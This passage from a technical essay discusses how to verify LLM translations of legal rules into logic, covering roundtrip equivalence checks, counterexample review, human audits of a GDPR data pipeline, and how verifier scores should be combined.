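Checking a rule is a different problem because a statute has no label. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) checks rules without one. A model translates a legal rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver then searches for a situation in which the two logical versions differ. If it finds none, they are equivalent.

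If they differ, a judge model identifies the first translation that went wrong and explains the error. The pipeline repairs that step, redoes the later ones and tests again, up to three times. The researchers tried this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code.

| Translating model | Diagnosing model | Traffic rules equivalent, before and after repair | Wildlife rules equivalent, before and after repair | Model calls per repaired rule (traffic, wildlife) |
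|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7%, 85.3% | 62.3%, 85.7% | 7.2, 9.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 61.3%, 82.7% | 66.2%, 77.9% | 14.6, 26.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.3%, 90.7% | 66.2%, 94.7% | 7.9, 6.1 |

GPT-5.2 judged its own translations poorly. It attributed the fault to the first step in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules, and each of those diagnoses made the pipeline redo every step. Much of this came from a prompt instruction to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When the researchers removed that instruction and reran the diagnoses, the shares fell to 9% and 16%.

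Passing the test is only moderate evidence that a rule is faithful. A separate language model compared each original rule with its English back-translation and found them unrelated or contradictory for about 16% of the rules that passed and 28% of those that failed, across all repair methods. That model makes mistakes on legal text, so neither figure is an error rate. Amrollahi and colleagues also identify a weakness that repair can't fix. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version and the second formal version will lack it too, so the two formal versions will be equivalent but both wrong. The Article 20 rule could lose "has provided to a controller" this way.

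Every repair method failed on the same 26 rules. Some contained exceptions that the back-translation had restated as positive rules, and others had nested conditions or thresholds that depended on a second quantity. These features are common in statutes, so a legal team should expect to review many such rules by hand.

A round trip gives false assurance about an emptied fact list if a designer relies on the equivalence test alone. An empty list becomes a description with no events, which becomes another empty list, so the test passes. The intermediate English version is more helpful if it spells out what the closed-world assumption adds. For Mara it would read: "Nobody requested portability. The data are not the requester's personal data. There is no contract or consent, and no automated processing." Anyone who has read the case will see that this is wrong.

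### Showing a reader one violation

A reader can often judge an example faster than a formula. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, used examples to check formal versions of Virginia's driving laws, which average 273 words. In their system, NeuroSTAR, several language-model generators each write a formula for the same law. The system finds sequences of events on which the formulas disagree, and language-model judges decide which of those sequences the law allows. The generators then revise their formulas until they settle on one. The judges ran on Kimi K2.5, which was also one of the two models used for the generators.

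For each final formula, a program produced one of the shortest sequences of events that would break it. Two of the researchers judged whether that sequence would also break the law as written, with instructions to say yes only if they were sure. A third settled disagreements. Of 108 laws, 107 led to a final formula, but one formula was trivially true, so no sequence could break it. The raters accepted the sequences for 89 of the other 106, or 83.9%.

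The method finds rules that forbid too much, because the examples they produce may show lawful behaviour. It can easily miss rules that forbid too little, because a formula that covers only one of a law's three prohibitions can still produce a valid example of violating that one. Saha and colleagues therefore treat a valid example as a necessary condition for a correct formula, and they suggest adding more examples of both forbidden and allowed behaviour.

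A formula's vocabulary can also hide an omission. One Virginia law defines aggressive driving through several acts, such as speeding and following too closely. The formula replaced these acts with a single proposition, "the car is driving aggressively", and required that it never be true. Any reader shown an example of a car driving aggressively would agree that it breaks the law, but the example wouldn't show that the formula had left out the definition.

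For the Article 20 rule, the most revealing example is one where the rule returns true. A program could print the only list of facts that gives this result, and a lawyer could try to think of a person who fits the list but has no right to portability, such as Mara with her taste profile. This check would not catch the emptied fact list, because it tests the rule and not the facts the agent extracted from a particular case.

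### What human reviewers found in the GDPR pipeline

In the GDPR pipeline, 400 samples passed four model verifiers, and human annotators selected 120 of these that seemed clear and unambiguous. Six annotators with experience in AI and legal reasoning then sorted the samples into good and bad cases. Each worked on a separate subset, so their agreement could not be measured. A legal expert reviewed their decisions.

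Nguyen and colleagues describe several of the bad cases but do not report how many there were, so the review shows that serious errors got past the verifiers but not how often. Because the annotators chose the clearer samples, the other 280 may well contain a larger share of errors.

In one case, a customer named Anna orders an asthma inhaler from an online pharmacy, MediShip, and leaves the box for marketing emails unticked. The question about marketing depends on whether the emails have a legal basis. According to the extracted facts, the emails are necessary for the contract, for a legal obligation and for the company's legitimate interests. The verifiers accepted these facts, although the scenario contradicts the first two claims and Anna's choice undermines the third.

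A loose passage requirement might have accepted them too, because the text includes sentences about the pharmacy needing Anna's data to fulfil her order and comply with the law. Those sentences concern the prescription, not the emails. A stricter requirement would record a purpose with each fact and require the quotation to match it.

The rules in a case about an employer contained a similar confusion. SteelForm, a manufacturer, hired an outside health provider to examine its machine operators, and its human-resources department wanted to see details such as anxiety scores. The GDPR lets the health provider process such data for occupational medicine. The formal rules treated the whole programme as one unit and extended that permission to the employer. Even if every fact had been supported by a sound quotation, the evaluator would still have reached the wrong result. It took someone who knew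 the law to notice that the rules should have treated the two organisations separately.

### Averages and shared blind spots

Averaging the scores made it easier for such cases to pass, because three high scores can outweigh a zero from the legal verifier. A sample with an empty fact list could score 94, 94, 94 and 0, which average 70.5 and clear the threshold of 70.

Nguyen and colleagues chose 70 as a practical compromise that would leave small errors for human reviewers to fix. That is reasonable if people review every sample, but the reviewers checked only 120 of the 400. Four small errors can also produce the same average as one fatal error.

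If every verifier had to give at least 70, the sample would fail, but so would more good samples. If each of four verifiers wrongly rejects 5% of good samples, and their mistakes are independent, then requiring all four to pass a sample rejects 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of the good ones. A designer can reject fewer good samples by averaging the scores for style and realism and letting only the checks on facts and law reject a sample on their own. The logical verifier in this pipeline sometimes ran out of time, and a timeout should count as a failed check until someone has looked at the sample.

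Adding verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three verifiers misses 20% of emptied lists. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of the lists. If they share a blind spot, all three can miss as many as 20%, which is no better than using one verifier. Models with similar training are likely to share some blind spots. The MediShip facts passed every verifier, and both L4L agents recorded the same unexplained weight. NeuroSTAR accepts a formula whenever all its generators agree. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the generators can all be wrong together, but found in tests that this was much less common than all being right.

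The Texas experiment gives some support for using a different model as the checker, since Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's errors much better than GPT-5.2 did. But Claude may simply be the better diagnostician, so the result doesn't show that mixing models helps in general. Combining different kinds of check is probably safer. A program that searches for a quotation isn't affected by how plausible an explanation sounds, and a person who reads the case without the label doesn't share the model's tendencies. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* gives an example from programming, where attempts to prove programs correct sometimes exposed faults in specifications that had already passed an equivalence check.

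### An order of checks for a small pipeline

The order below combines the methods above. It is not a published protocol and is untested as a whole. It assumes a constructed pipeline with 200 portability cases, one shared Article 20 rule and yes-or-no labels. Checks that take little work come early, and no model receives a label at any stage.

1. A lawyer compares the rule with the article, using a few examples of people who have the right and people who lack it. The team then locks the rule, so the extracting agent can't change it.
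2. The agent answers "stated", "denied" or "not mentioned" for all five propositions, with quotations. The pipeline saves the answers before it computes any outcome.
3. A program rejects missing answers and quotations that don't appear in the text. It flags empty lists, and lists where no single switch would change the outcome.
4. A different model extracts the facts again. A person reads every case where the two lists differ, along with the flagged ones.
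5. The team edits 20 cases, including at least ten where the edit should make the outcome true, and checks that the right fact changes.
6. A person who has seen neither the labels nor the extracted lists writes fact lists for 30 random cases, and the team reports precision and recall.
7. Only now does the team compare outcomes with labels. A person rereads every mismatch and an equal number of matches, and any correction needs a passage to support it.

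The models perform 420 extractions in total, which would cost a little over $3 at LexGuard's average price per call. People's time is by far the larger expense. For instance, if the two models disagree on 15% of the cases, someone has to read 30 cases in step 4, plus the 30 in step 6 and those in step 7.

Mara's emptied list would probably fail at step 4. The first agent writes "not mentioned" five times, but the second model finds four facts, and the person who reads the case restores them. The outcome then becomes true, which conflicts with the label at step 7. Because the facts are already settled, the reviewer checks the rule and finds that it has no condition about whether Mara provided the data. The lawyer adds one, and the team reruns all 200 cases.
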